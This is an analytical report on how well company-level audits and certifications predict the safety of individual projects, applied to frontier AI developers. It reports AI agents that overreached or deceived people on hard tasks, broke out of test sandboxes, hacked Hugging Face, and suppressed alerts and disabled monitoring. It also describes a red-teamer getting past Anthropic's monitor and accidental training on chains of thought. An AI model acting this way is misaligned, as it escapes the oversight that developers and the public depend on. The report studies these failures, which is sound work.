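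Schaeffer and colleagues give no counts, so their article doesn't show whether these problems affected most suppliers or a few. Their complaints led to changes in the scheme. Ratings now expired after three years, and a company could no longer use its own employee as lead appraiser. The appraisal disclosure statement, which describes what the appraisers covered, had to list the projects examined and the percentage sampled. Mike Phillips of the Software Engineering Institute, writing in CrossTalk (2007), adds that the new method broadened sampling across the appraised unit, to build confidence that the processes were well established there. Both articles came out within a year of the changes, too early to know whether the gap between ratings and practice had narrowed.

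The institute also published a guidebook for buyers, *Understanding and Leveraging a Supplier's CMMI Efforts* (Elm, Jeffery and colleagues, 2007), which warns that high ratings alone do not guarantee that a programme will succeed. *CMMI—Update and Next Steps* (Baldwin, 2007) shows why with a diagram of a corporation whose level is based on a few projects in one division, while the buyer's project is elsewhere. In Baldwin's summary, the guidebook advises buyers to ask about the processes that matter most to their project instead of demanding a level, to find out which part of the company the appraisers examined, and to check after signing that their own project is using the processes the supplier promised.

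ISACA's *CMMI Acquisition Handbook* (2025) still gives government buyers similar advice, telling them to ask bidders for the disclosure statement, the appraisers' final findings and a performance report, as well as the appraisal number. A buyer with those documents knows much more than one who has only looked up the level in the public directory, but the findings still concern projects that somebody else commissioned.

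### Certificates and decoupling

The idea of decoupling comes from sociology. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, then keep those structures separate from the actual work. For example, a factory may need an environmental certificate to keep a large customer. If the required procedures fit the work badly, the easiest course is to write them up, appoint somebody to maintain the files and leave production unchanged.

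This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. The person who maintains the files may believe that the procedures are in use, while production staff may see them as something for the auditors. Announced visits help this continue because staff have time to update the records. *ISO Certificates as Organizational Degrees?* (Boiral, 2012) compares some companies' preparations to cramming for an exam. Managers have little reason to close the gap as long as the certificate brings in customers and nothing goes wrong.

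Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, compared the environmental performance of uncertified facilities with that of facilities certified to ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management systems. They also grouped the certified facilities by how well each had implemented the standard. Neither the certified facilities as a whole nor those with low-quality implementation performed significantly differently from the uncertified ones, but those with high-quality implementation performed better.

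Ferron Vilchez (2016), who studies symbolic adoption of the standard, explains that low implementation here meant spending little time or money on maintaining and updating the system. Some of those facilities may have wanted only the certificate. Others may have lacked the staff or skill to do better, which is a difference in ability more than decoupling. The distinction matters little to customers because they see the same certificate in either case.

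A certificate can be useful to a customer even if a study finds no significant overall difference between certified and uncertified facilities. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of certified facilities implement the standard well and pollute 20% less than uncertified ones, while the other 60% pollute as much as uncertified ones. Certified facilities then pollute 8% less on average. Detecting an 8% difference as reliably as a 20% difference requires about six times as many facilities, because the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so a modest study could easily miss it.

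Larger studies have found benefits. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined more than 3,000 US facilities subject to the Clean Air Act and found that ISO 14001 certification improved compliance with the law, after accounting for facilities' choice of whether to certify. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) studied OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard. It found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, and that injuries and illnesses fell by about a fifth after certification.

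A customer choosing between suppliers can take reassurance from both findings about OHSAS 18001, because it does not matter to the customer whether the certificate made a workplace safer or attracted workplaces that were already safe. A regulator considering compulsory certification can rely only on the improvement after certification, because once every company must hold the certificate, it no longer identifies the careful ones. Companies that never wanted the certificate also have the strongest reason to do the minimum.

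These are averages over many facilities, so they are compatible with Aravind and Christmann's results. Certification can make a facility more likely to be well run even if a large minority, or even a majority, of certified facilities are no better than uncertified ones.

### How much safety varies inside one company

Work groups in the same company can differ in safety even when nobody is hiding anything. *A Group-Level Model of Safety Climate* (Zohar, 2000) examined safety climate in 53 work groups at one manufacturing company. Safety climate is workers' shared sense of how much safety really counts, for instance whether their supervisor still insists on the rules when production is behind schedule. Members of the same group largely agreed, but the groups differed. The groups' answers also predicted minor injuries over the following five months, after Zohar adjusted for how risky each group's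 work was.

*A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) extended the research to about 400 work groups in 36 plants. Groups in plants with a better overall safety climate tended to have a better climate themselves, so a judgement about the plant gave some information about its groups. But the plant's climate affected workers' behaviour only through the climate in their own group. Climate still varied between groups in the same plant, which Zohar and Luria attribute to supervisors, who decide how to apply the company's procedures when safety competes with speed.

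They also found less variation where procedures were more formal and where workers agreed more about the company's priorities, because supervisors then had less room to decide for themselves. This effect was smaller than the link between plant and group climate. Clear rules can therefore make a company-wide rating somewhat more informative about each group, but the remaining differences still limit how closely a single rating can track a company's projects.

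Questionnaires record only what workers perceive, and a group can feel safe because it has never understood a hazard. The injuries in the 2000 study were minor and fairly frequent, which made it possible to compare groups over a few months. Neither study provides much evidence about rare disasters.

### The good assessment before the Longford explosion

On 25 September 1998, an explosion at Esso's gas plant at Longford in Victoria, Australia, killed two workers, injured eight and disrupted the state's gas supply for more than two weeks. The flow of hot oil to a heat exchanger had stopped, and the exchanger had become so cold that its steel turned brittle. When operators restarted the flow, the steel cracked and released a cloud of gas, which ignited.

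About six months before the explosion at Esso's Longford plant, a team from its parent company, Exxon, assessed Esso's safety management system and reported favourably on it. *Lessons from Longford* (Hopkins, 2000) compares that assessment with the public inquiry's findings. Esso had never carried out the systematic hazard study it had planned for the plant, and it had not trained the operators in the danger of cold metal. Part of the plant had become dangerously cold about a month before the explosion, but nobody had entered the event in the incident-reporting system.

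The unreported event is a sign of decoupling, since Esso had a reporting system but staff did not use it for the kind of event that mattered most. Esso also measured the wrong thing. In 1997 it had no injuries that kept a worker off work, and it won an industry award for this. Such injuries mostly come from falls, cuts and strains, and a company can prevent them very well without learning anything about brittle steel. The missing hazard study was a simpler failure, which an assessor could have discovered by asking to see the study.

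The assessors' ties to Esso may also have played a part. They came from outside the Australian company but from within the same corporate group, and an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat showed that an auditor's ties to the company can distort the findings. Longford alone does not show how much this mattered, because a fully independent team might also have trusted the paperwork.

In *How Audits Fail According to Accident Investigations*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) collected investigators' counterfactual claims from dozens of reports on major accidents. These claims have the form "if the audit had done this, somebody would have found the problem". They are useful as a list of ways in which audits can fail, but less reliable as explanations, because an investigator who already knows which valve or procedure failed can easily say where the auditor should have looked. The auditor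 had hundreds of possible places to look and did not know which would matter.

Accident reports also cannot show how often a favourable audit is wrong, because they leave out plants that received a good audit and then ran safely. They also leave out audits that found a fault before it could kill anyone.

| Invented figures over ten years | Favourable audit | Unfavourable audit |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 900 | 100 |
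| Major accidents | 9 | 5 |
| Accidents per 100 plants | 1 | 5 |

Plants with a favourable audit had a fifth of the accident rate of other plants. Nine of the 14 accidents (64%) still followed a favourable audit, because most plants had one. Someone who read only the accident reports could wrongly conclude that the audits were useless or worse, because the reports contain only the second row of the table and the rates can't be calculated without the first.

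In *Audit Masquerade* (2024), the same researchers, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, avoided this problem by starting from audits instead of accidents. They examined more than 300 corrective actions from safety audits and found that most dealt with documents and administration, and few directly addressed serious hazards. This suggests that the failure at Longford, where assessors looked at the management system and overlooked the plant itself, is not limited to cases that ended in disaster, though it does not prove that the audits failed to prevent accidents.

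### Which findings apply to AI developers

It makes more sense to ask which causes of these findings are also present at AI developers than to apply the numbers directly. The software studies covered business systems whose requirements somebody could usually write down, and the other studies covered factories that did much the same work every day. A frontier developer, by contrast, has a few very large training runs, and each may use new methods.

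The finding about large and complex projects suggests that maturity would help with a frontier training run, which is both. But Harter and colleagues also found that a higher level did little to reduce the share of defects before acceptance that were severe when requirements were unclear, and AI developers struggle to say exactly what a safe model must and must not do. The study doesn't show which effect would be stronger in a training run. Maturity probably helps most with work that can be specified exactly, such as keeping the chain of thought away from the scoring code, and least with deciding whether an evaluation would reveal a dangerous capability.

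The Defense Department's complaint about new projects applies more strongly to AI developers. A software house that is slow to adopt its standard processes on a new contract still has years of similar work in which to catch up. An AI developer's most dangerous project is usually its newest, which is also the least likely to resemble what the auditor examined. The pace of change also differs. The organisation that Harter and colleagues studied took 12 years to go from level 1 to level 3, whereas Anthropic's rewritten safety framework reached version 3.4 in about five months. Treating an appraisal as valid for three years makes sense only if the company's processes stay recognisably the same for that long.

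The department's remedy is harder to apply to AI. The department could inspect the project it had commissioned, but most AI customers buy access to a model that the developer has already trained, with no contract for the training run and no right to inspect it. A government with a large contract could demand the equivalent of the appraisers' findings, and a regulator might require them, but an ordinary business customer would have to rely on other people's checks.

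A research lead at an AI developer deciding whether to delay a launch for more testing is in much the same position as Zohar and Luria's supervisors. But their studies would be difficult to repeat at a single developer, because a handful of frontier teams is too few for the statistical analysis. A company average is also less stable with so few large projects than it would be for a factory with 53 work groups, because one badly run project changes it considerably.

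AI developers face the same pressure to decouple, because customers ask for certificates and certifiers look largely at records. Aravind and Christmann could compare facilities by their environmental performance, and the software researchers could count defects. There is no comparable public measure of how safely a training run was conducted, so nobody can yet tell which AI developers' certificates reflect their practice, or how common decoupling is among them.

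Longford is the closest parallel, even though it is a single case from a different industry, because the worst AI accidents would also be rare and unlike the everyday failures that companies count. A developer's success in reducing its chatbot's offensive answers and its good record on customer complaints would not show whether it could contain an agent that was working against its instructions inside the company. An auditor who sees such a record should ask, as Exxon's team could have at Longford, whether anyone has studied how this particular project could go badly wrong, and should ask to see the study.

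## What AI developers' projects did while the companies were being assessed

Harter and colleagues could compare maturity levels with defects because one software developer had records of both going back 20 years. A similar study of AI developers would need company ratings and independent scores for many training runs, evaluations and deployments. Developers don't publish such scores, but they do disclose some of their failures, and researchers, journalists and a state attorney general have revealed others. For each failure, we can ask what outsiders had concluded about the company and whether this would have warned anyone about the project that failed.

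### One rule, broken at two companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have nearly the same policy on chains of thought. OpenAI says in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it has a policy against grading chains of thought directly when it trains reasoning models. It adopted the policy after its own research confirmed the risk of doing so.

Anthropic lists two exceptions to its rule for Mythos Preview. The first, which looks deliberate, is that some of the transcripts from earlier models that Anthropic used as training examples went through filters that could read the chain of thought. The second is the technical error behind the 8% of exposed episodes. In some of those episodes, the reasoning also reached preference models, which score answers by how much people are likely to approve of them. A script that checks a spreadsheet total may ignore the reasoning, but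 a preference model could easily favour reasoning that sounds agreeable. The exposure therefore probably had no effect in many of the 8% of episodes, but could have changed how the model reasons in others.

Anthropic thinks it plausible that the error had some effect on Mythos Preview's ability to keep secrets. In one test, a model has to carry out a side task without a monitor noticing. Earlier models almost never managed this while reasoning at length, but Mythos Preview succeeded nearly 4% of the time. Mythos Preview is also more capable in general, so the test cannot show whether the error contributed.

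OpenAI found accidental grading of the models' reasoning in some of the training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.5 was not affected. In the worst-affected models, the grading involved under 3.8% of samples. OpenAI saw no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research read an early draft of the analysis, and OpenAI revised it to address Redwood's most important criticisms.

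Anthropic had broken the rule before. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier error that exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Exposure also occurred with the older Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid it at all. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after noticing the small error in Opus 4.6. The larger error went unnoticed through the training of two models before it reached Mythos Preview.

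Redwood also suggests, in what it calls wild speculation, that many groups at Anthropic may have been building training environments in parallel, with nobody responsible for checking that all of them hid the reasoning. If so, checking 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have revealed the problem in a few hours. With 8% of samples exposed, the chance of all 100 looking clean is about 1 in 4,000 (0.92^100). The same check would have caught the earlier error, which affected 0.01% of samples, only about 1% of the time. The person checking would also have had to know that exposure mattered.

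Redwood criticises the lapses but does not take them as representative of Anthropic's safety work, because Anthropic's argument that its models are safe did not depend much on reading their chains of thought. It thinks Anthropic tries harder with the measures it does depend on. That may be right, but Anthropic also admitted to errors in monitoring, evaluation and security, which are more central to its safety case. If a company's care varies between safeguards, an overall rating averages across safeguards as well as projects.

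In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its training signal away from the chain of thought. Redwood had some grounds for this, since OpenAI's models wrote quite openly about their intention to misbehave, and it had heard that staff were working hard to protect the rule. OpenAI then disclosed lapses in several training runs. Redwood was well informed but had been wrong about those runs, probably because OpenAI did not yet know about the lapses either.

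Within each company, some runs or parts of runs complied and others did not, even though they were under the same policy and management. A company-level rating for this safeguard would therefore have been a poor guide to any particular run. Two companies and one safeguard are far too few to estimate *s*, the share of variation that lies between companies, but they show that we can't assume *s* is high just because a rule is simple and everyone agrees with it.

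Even a review of a single model may miss this kind of fault. On 12 March 2026, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, after reading the unredacted version. Less than four weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that the larger error had affected that model. It is unclear whether METR knew of the error in March. If Anthropic had not yet found it, even the unredacted report could not have mentioned it.

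### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is a better test of company-level assessment because METR set out to examine Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as companies. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes tests of AI agents' capabilities on four of METR's benchmarks, two from elsewhere and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. The agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did much worse when a task needed strategic judgement or stealth.

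To assess agents' motives, METR collected incidents from published documents, private company reports and its own tests. It charted each incident by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its limits and how much it had done to hide this. On hard tasks, agents routinely overreached or deceived people to finish, or to look as if they had. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an egregious step to gain lasting power.

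To assess opportunity, METR looked at how the companies monitored their agents. The monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied, and METR judged that someone could disable or fool it. METR also concluded that reading the models' reasoning was likely to work as a safeguard. Part of its evidence was the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Statements about intentions cannot rule out a bug, and Anthropic and OpenAI could both have made them truthfully, since their exposures were accidents. METR's conclusion does not depend on those statements, because it had stronger evidence, including information about how the models are built and tests of how they perform without written reasoning.

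In the most direct check of a working safeguard, a METR researcher spent three weeks trying to get past the system that monitors internal use at Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the monitor in use during Mythos Preview's early deployment largely withstood 5 of 10 medium-effort strategies. A later version, which reasons before it gives a verdict, withstood 7.5 of 10. Neither version caught the researcher's best strategy. METR cautions that the researcher planned the attacks in private notes, and that monitors with access to those notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. The same attack would be very hard for a model that has to think in monitored text.

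This exercise produced a finding that a customer could use, with a named system and a success rate, but it covered only one system at one company.

METR disclosed that companies could leave the pilot without public notice until they approved the use of their confidential information, so readers cannot tell whether other companies started and withdrew. Participants could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned these changes only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Participants saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but could not veto it.

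METR also acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. This is a reasonable way to protect the main conclusion, but it is most likely to leave out small, embarrassing facts about particular projects, which readers need when deciding whether to trust a project.

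### The incidents that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The test environment was meant to be isolated, but the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026). OpenAI later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). At least two safeguards therefore failed or were missing in the same project.

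NPR also reports that Anthropic and Meta found their systems had hacked into places they should not have. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. At least three of the four companies in METR's pilot have therefore had such incidents.

Whether this counts against the pilot depends on whether METR had looked at the places that failed.

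| Project | What was missing or faulty | How it relates to METR's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber test, July 2026 | Isolation of the test environment, monitoring of the agents | A test, held four months after the assessment window |
| Anthropic's evaluations, from April 2026 | Configuration of the test environments | Tests, starting after the window |
| OpenAI's internal agents, disclosed in October 2026 | Monitoring that agents could switch off | The kind of project METR was asking about |

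METR's main question was about the agents that staff used inside a company. In its executive summary, METR describes looking at how the companies used and monitored AI internally but does not mention inspecting the environments where they tested new models. An evaluation campaign can have its own network settings, monitoring and staff, so good control of internal agents would not guarantee a safe test.

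METR's conclusion covered February and March, and METR warned that the risk would probably grow substantially in the following months, so a failure in July does not contradict that conclusion.

In hindsight, METR's report was a good warning about the industry. It found that agents routinely overreached on hard tasks, and its examples included breaking out of isolated environments and getting unauthorised access to the internet. A safety manager who read it in May had good reason to check the isolation of every test, but no way to tell that OpenAI's cyber evaluation needed attention most urgently.

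The row about OpenAI's internal agents comes from the California lawsuit, as reported in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). According to the state, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In the spring, METR had reached much the same general conclusion about monitoring in the areas it examined.

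METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, but measuring what a model can do does not by itself include inspecting the environment in which the developer will run its next test. An assessment of the model alone would therefore not have filled the gap. METR separately investigated the Hugging Face incident and published the results in August, after the damage had occurred.

Anthropic had already disclosed in April that its automated monitoring of internal use did not cover reinforcement learning or most evaluations. It added that its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run during training and testing, might sometimes be misconfigured in a way that a model like Mythos Preview could exploit. Staff kept records of all training episodes and most evaluations so they could investigate afterwards, but this does little to stop an agent in the middle of a test. Readers could have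 learned more about where Anthropic would have trouble next from these admissions than from METR's joint conclusion or the company's C+ in the *AI Safety Index*.

The document is 60 pages long and admits to many weaknesses, most of which have not led to any known incident. Without hindsight, a reader in April would have needed some luck, or a reason to care about evaluations in particular, to pick out the sandboxes.

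### Departures that companies report themselves

Companies' admissions are often the only public evidence about a single project. Anthropic has published some since at least October 2024, when it acknowledged finishing one set of evaluations three days later than its safety policy required. A reviewer could find a lapse like that by comparing two dates. The errors in the Mythos Preview report are harder to find and more informative about how the work was done.

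Anthropic reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think they posed a significant safety risk with this model, but wrote that this standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models". It judged the overall risk to be very low, though higher than for earlier models. These statements are compatible because the overall judgement is about the chance that the model's own actions lead to serious harm, not about how carefully Anthropic worked.

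The admissions in the report are also of quite different kinds:

| What Anthropic disclosed | What kind of problem it is |
|---|---|
| Reward code could read the chain of thought | Staff broke a rule by accident |
| A check before training fixed numerous faulty environments but missed some | The safeguard ran and was imperfect |
| Staff tested a later stage of the monitoring system on five transcripts | Nobody knows how well the safeguard works |
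| Staff began using the model without knowing how much risk it posed | A decision rested on too little information |

Only the exposure of the chain of thought clearly broke a stated rule, so an auditor who counted departures from policy might record only that one. The monitoring entry arguably deserves more attention. The stage it describes discards 95% of the alarms it receives from one of the monitors before a researcher sees them. It passed on four of the five test transcripts (80%), but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 28% to 99%. Anthropic also said that it regularly changed the filters at this stage without measuring the effect on detection.

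Some disclosed failures are a sign of good practice, because a company that never tested for them would have had none to report. Anthropic has tested its alignment audit four times by training models to misbehave. It reported that the audit missed the most recent of these models, though its monitoring of the model in use did catch it.

Outsiders sometimes accuse a company of departing from its policy, and the company denies it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had failed to keep its safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI disputes the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). California law now makes these commitments binding, so more depends on such disputes. They are also hard to settle when the commitments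 are as loosely worded as those Stelling and colleagues found.

### California's complaint against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance. Bonta's office claims that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company also pointed to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports published since July, according to the Associated Press.

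The state alleges that OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times in tests. NPR notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. If the figure is right, people who judged OpenAI from the public record did not know about some of these incidents.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself reported these cases and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. "Lost control" could cover anything from an agent that briefly contacted a website to one that attacked a company for days. One badly configured environment could also account for many of the cases, just as one error at Anthropic affected three models.

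The count also doesn't show what share of OpenAI's test campaigns failed. If each loss of control happened in a different campaign, 80 losses would mean a failure rate of 20% for a hypothetical total of 400 campaigns, but 0.2% for a hypothetical total of 40,000. Without the real total, the count can't show whether a typical OpenAI test was badly run or whether the company ran an enormous number of tests and a few went wrong.

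Bonta blames an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety. He is drawing a conclusion about the company from its projects, while a customer who relies on a rating does the reverse. His conclusion needs separate evidence, such as similar failures in unrelated projects or records of managers turning down safeguards that researchers had asked for. OpenAI's admission about monitoring supports it somewhat, but leaves unclear why the company went without the monitoring. Culture would be a weaker explanation if most of the cases came from one faulty component.

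A lawsuit may eventually produce better evidence about individual projects than a voluntary assessment, because a court can order a defendant to hand over documents, while the companies in METR's pilot could leave without explanation. But both sides in a lawsuit choose their evidence to win, so the documents that become public may be no more representative of OpenAI's projects than the incidents that prompted the case.

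### Why a candid company can look worse

Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. The public record of lapses therefore depends partly on how hard companies look for them and how willing they are to disclose them.

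Suppose two companies have 100 projects each.

| Invented figures | Company E | Company F |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with a lapse | 10 | 30 |
| Share of lapses that staff notice | 80% | 20% |
| Share of noticed lapses that the company discloses | 100% | 50% |
| Lapses the public hears about | 8 | 3 |

Company F has three times as many lapses as the other company, but the public hears of fewer than half as many. Ranking the two by known incidents would therefore put them in the wrong order. An auditor who treated a long incident log as a bad sign could make the same mistake, and would also give companies a reason to keep their logs short.

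On 16 September, OpenAI published a new framework for disclosing incidents, under which it would report them "even when significance is uncertain". If it follows the framework, its number of known incidents should rise even if its projects become no riskier. OpenAI would then look worse than it did in the past and worse than competitors that disclose less.

The bias also affects what the cases can show about assessments. Most of the detail here comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave outsiders access and published a good deal about their own mistakes. Developers that nobody has assessed may have had more lapses, with fewer people in a position to find them, so the cases don't show that outside scrutiny goes with bad practice.

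METR assessed four companies, too few for almost any useful statistical comparison, and did not rank them. Even if it had, and someone had later measured how safe the companies' projects were, a random ranking would have matched the true order about 4% of the time, because four companies can be ranked in only 24 ways. A perfect match would therefore be only modest evidence that the assessment worked, and an imperfect match would be weaker evidence.

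Two companies broke a simple rule that both wanted to follow, and well-informed outsiders had praised one of them for following it. These cases show only that a clear policy and a good reputation do not guarantee compliance in a particular training run. They don't show how often such failures happen, because hardly anybody has counted the projects that followed the rule. OpenAI's automated scan of past training comes closest to such a count, since a search that covers every run can also identify the runs that complied.

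## Which projects to examine, and how many

OpenAI could search all of its past training for one fault because software did the searching. For most safeguards, an auditor has to read records and question staff, and has time to examine only some of the company's projects. In the first invented example, four of Company A's ten large training runs skipped the safeguard, and all 30 routine updates followed it. The auditor knows none of this and can examine seven of the 40 projects.

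### Making sure the list is complete

The company usually writes the project list, and an auditor cannot select a project that isn't on it. Suppose Company A forgets to list two of its four failing runs. An auditor who picks seven of the remaining 38 projects at random has a 34% chance of finding a failing run, compared with 55% from the full list. If all four are missing, the chance is zero, even if the auditor examines more of the listed projects.

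To test whether the list of projects is complete, the auditor has to start from other records and check whether each project they mention is on the list. Starting from the list and asking for each project's records shows only that the listed projects exist. The best records for this test are those that people keep for their own reasons, such as paying for hardware.

| Record | What the auditor matches to the list | What it tends to miss |
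|---|---|---|
| Compute records | Every large job on the company's own and rented chips | Small evaluations, and work on somebody else's hardware |
| Staff assignments | What each team and contractor worked on | Side projects that no manager assigned |
| Release logs | Every model version that staff or customers could use, traced back to its training run | Runs that never led to a release |

Compute records are the hardest to dispute, because a large training run costs too much to be missing from the accounts. Suppose the company's chips ran for 50 million hours in a year and the listed projects account for 44 million. The other 6 million may be failed jobs and small experiments, but they could include an unlisted training run, so the auditor should ask about the largest unexplained jobs first.

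The auditor can also estimate how many projects are missing from both lists, using a method ecologists use to count fish. Say the company lists 40 projects, the auditor independently finds 36 in the compute records, and 32 appear on both lists. The company's list contains 32 of the auditor's 36, or 89%. If it contains the same share of all projects, there are 40 / 0.89 = 45 in total. The two lists together name 44, so about one is missing from both. This assumes that being missing from one list doesn't make a project more likely to be missing from the other. A small evaluation run by outsiders could easily be missing from both, so the estimate is probably too low.

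In a CMMI appraisal, the appraiser sends a list of the company's projects to the CMMI Institute, which draws the sample. According to Ask the CMMI Appraiser (2021), the list must include every project. CMMI Institute's *Appraisal Project and Organizational Support Function Eligibility* bars projects that ended or became inactive more than six months before the appraisal, and the institute has rejected appraisals that included them. The institute also found that some appraisers were listing only closed projects, and reminded them that active and new projects are eligible. It now checks project dates more closely, which can identify projects that are too old but can't detect projects missing from the list.

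The six-month limit would be a mistake for AI because a model can stay in use, and any lapse in its training can continue to have effects, long after the training ends. A training run should stay on the list for as long as anyone uses the model it produced.

Some projects may be too confidential for the auditor to see. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from the body that accredits certifiers in India, reproduces a rule for this from ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold anything relevant, such as source code or records of how well controls work. If the certifier can't audit the system adequately without it, the audit must wait until the client grants access. An auditor working from a project list can ask the same question about each project, and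 should keep withheld projects on the list, marked as unexamined.

### Random, stratified and risk-based selection

One way to choose projects from a complete list is a simple random draw, which gives every project the same chance of selection. Neither the company's preferences nor the auditor's hunches affect the choice, and the auditor can calculate the chance of missing a problem. But if the auditor draws seven projects from 40, each has only a 17.5% chance of selection, so the auditor will probably not examine the company's largest run.

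Stratified selection means dividing the list of projects into groups, such as large runs and routine updates, and drawing at random within each. The auditor can then examine a greater share of the group that matters more, but needs to weight the results by group size to estimate a failure rate for the whole company. Suppose the auditor examines five of Company A's ten large runs and two of its 30 updates, and two of the large runs fail. The raw failure rate is two in seven, or 29%. Applying each group's failure rate to the whole group gives four failures among the large runs and none among the updates, so the estimate for the company is four in 40, or 10%.

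Risk-based selection relies on the auditor's judgement of where problems are likely. A good auditor will find more problems this way than by choosing projects at random, but the result applies only to the projects examined. If three out of seven suspicious projects fail, it doesn't follow that 43% of the company's projects would. If all seven pass, the auditor may have suspected the wrong ones.

The auditor should combine these methods. It should always examine the largest training runs, since they produce the most capable models and their size is easy to check against the compute records. It should also always examine any project that gives a highly capable model tools and a possible route to the internet, whatever the project's size. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in an evaluation, which may use little computing power compared with training.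 The auditor should then choose some of the remaining projects at random, which gives some protection against portfolio blindness because the auditor may be wrong about which projects are harmless.

### What seven projects can show

Let *N* be the number of projects on the list, *K* the number that fail and *n* the number examined. For a simple random draw, the hypergeometric formula gives the chance that the auditor misses every failing project:

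P(miss all) = C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The numerator counts the samples that contain only passing projects, and the denominator counts all possible samples. For Company A, *N* is 40, *K* is 4 and *n* is 7. The fraction simplifies if we imagine placing the four failing runs one by one among the 40 projects, 33 of which the auditor leaves unexamined:

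P(miss all) = (33 × 32 × 31 × 30) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) = 0.448

The auditor finds at least one of the four failing runs 55% of the time. To raise that to at least 95%, the auditor would have to examine 21 projects, more than half the list.

| Projects examined, out of 40 | Chance of finding at least one of four failing projects | Most failing projects still compatible with a clean sample |
|---|---|---|
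| 4 | 36% | 20 |
| 7 | 55% | 12 |
| 10 | 70% | 9 |
| 21 | 96% | 3 |
| 30 | 99.8% | 2 |

The last column shows how many projects could still be failing when an auditor has found no failures. If 12 of the 40 projects failed, a random sample of seven would include no failures 6.4% of the time. If 13 failed, this would happen 4.8% of the time. An auditor who finds no failures in seven projects can therefore rule out 13 failing projects at 95% confidence, but not 12, which is a failure rate of 30%, although 12 isn't the most likely number.

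These figures also assume that the auditor recognises every failing project in the sample. If the auditor recognises a failing project only 70% of the time, the chance of finding at least one at Company A drops from 55% to 42%. It can therefore be better to examine fewer projects more carefully.

Stratifying changes the odds considerably, but whether it helps depends on where the failures are. The last column of the next table covers the case where the four failures were among the updates instead.

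| Invented example: projects examined | Finds at least one if the four failures are among the 10 large runs | Finds at least one if they are among the 30 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 7 at random from all 40 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 large runs, 5 updates | 67% | 54% |
| 5 large runs, 2 updates | 98% | 25% |
| All 10 large runs, 4 updates | 100% | 45% |

By examining five large runs and two updates, the auditor would almost certainly find a failing run at Company A for the same amount of work as a simple random draw, but would be much less likely to find failures among the updates. This is usually worthwhile because a lapse in a large run is likely to matter more, but the auditor should not then claim to have checked the updates carefully.

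### The square-root rule

The figure of seven comes from MD 1, a document on certifying companies with many sites, such as banks with many branches. It was published by the International Accreditation Forum, which set common rules for certifiers around the world. Under the June 2023 version (IAF, 2023), a certifier's first audit must cover at least the square root of the number of sites, rounded up. For a company with 40 sites, the square root is 6.3, so the certifier visits seven. The yearly surveillance audits need 0.6 times the square root, or four sites. Recertification after three years needs the full square root, or 0.8 times it (six sites) if the company's management system has worked well.

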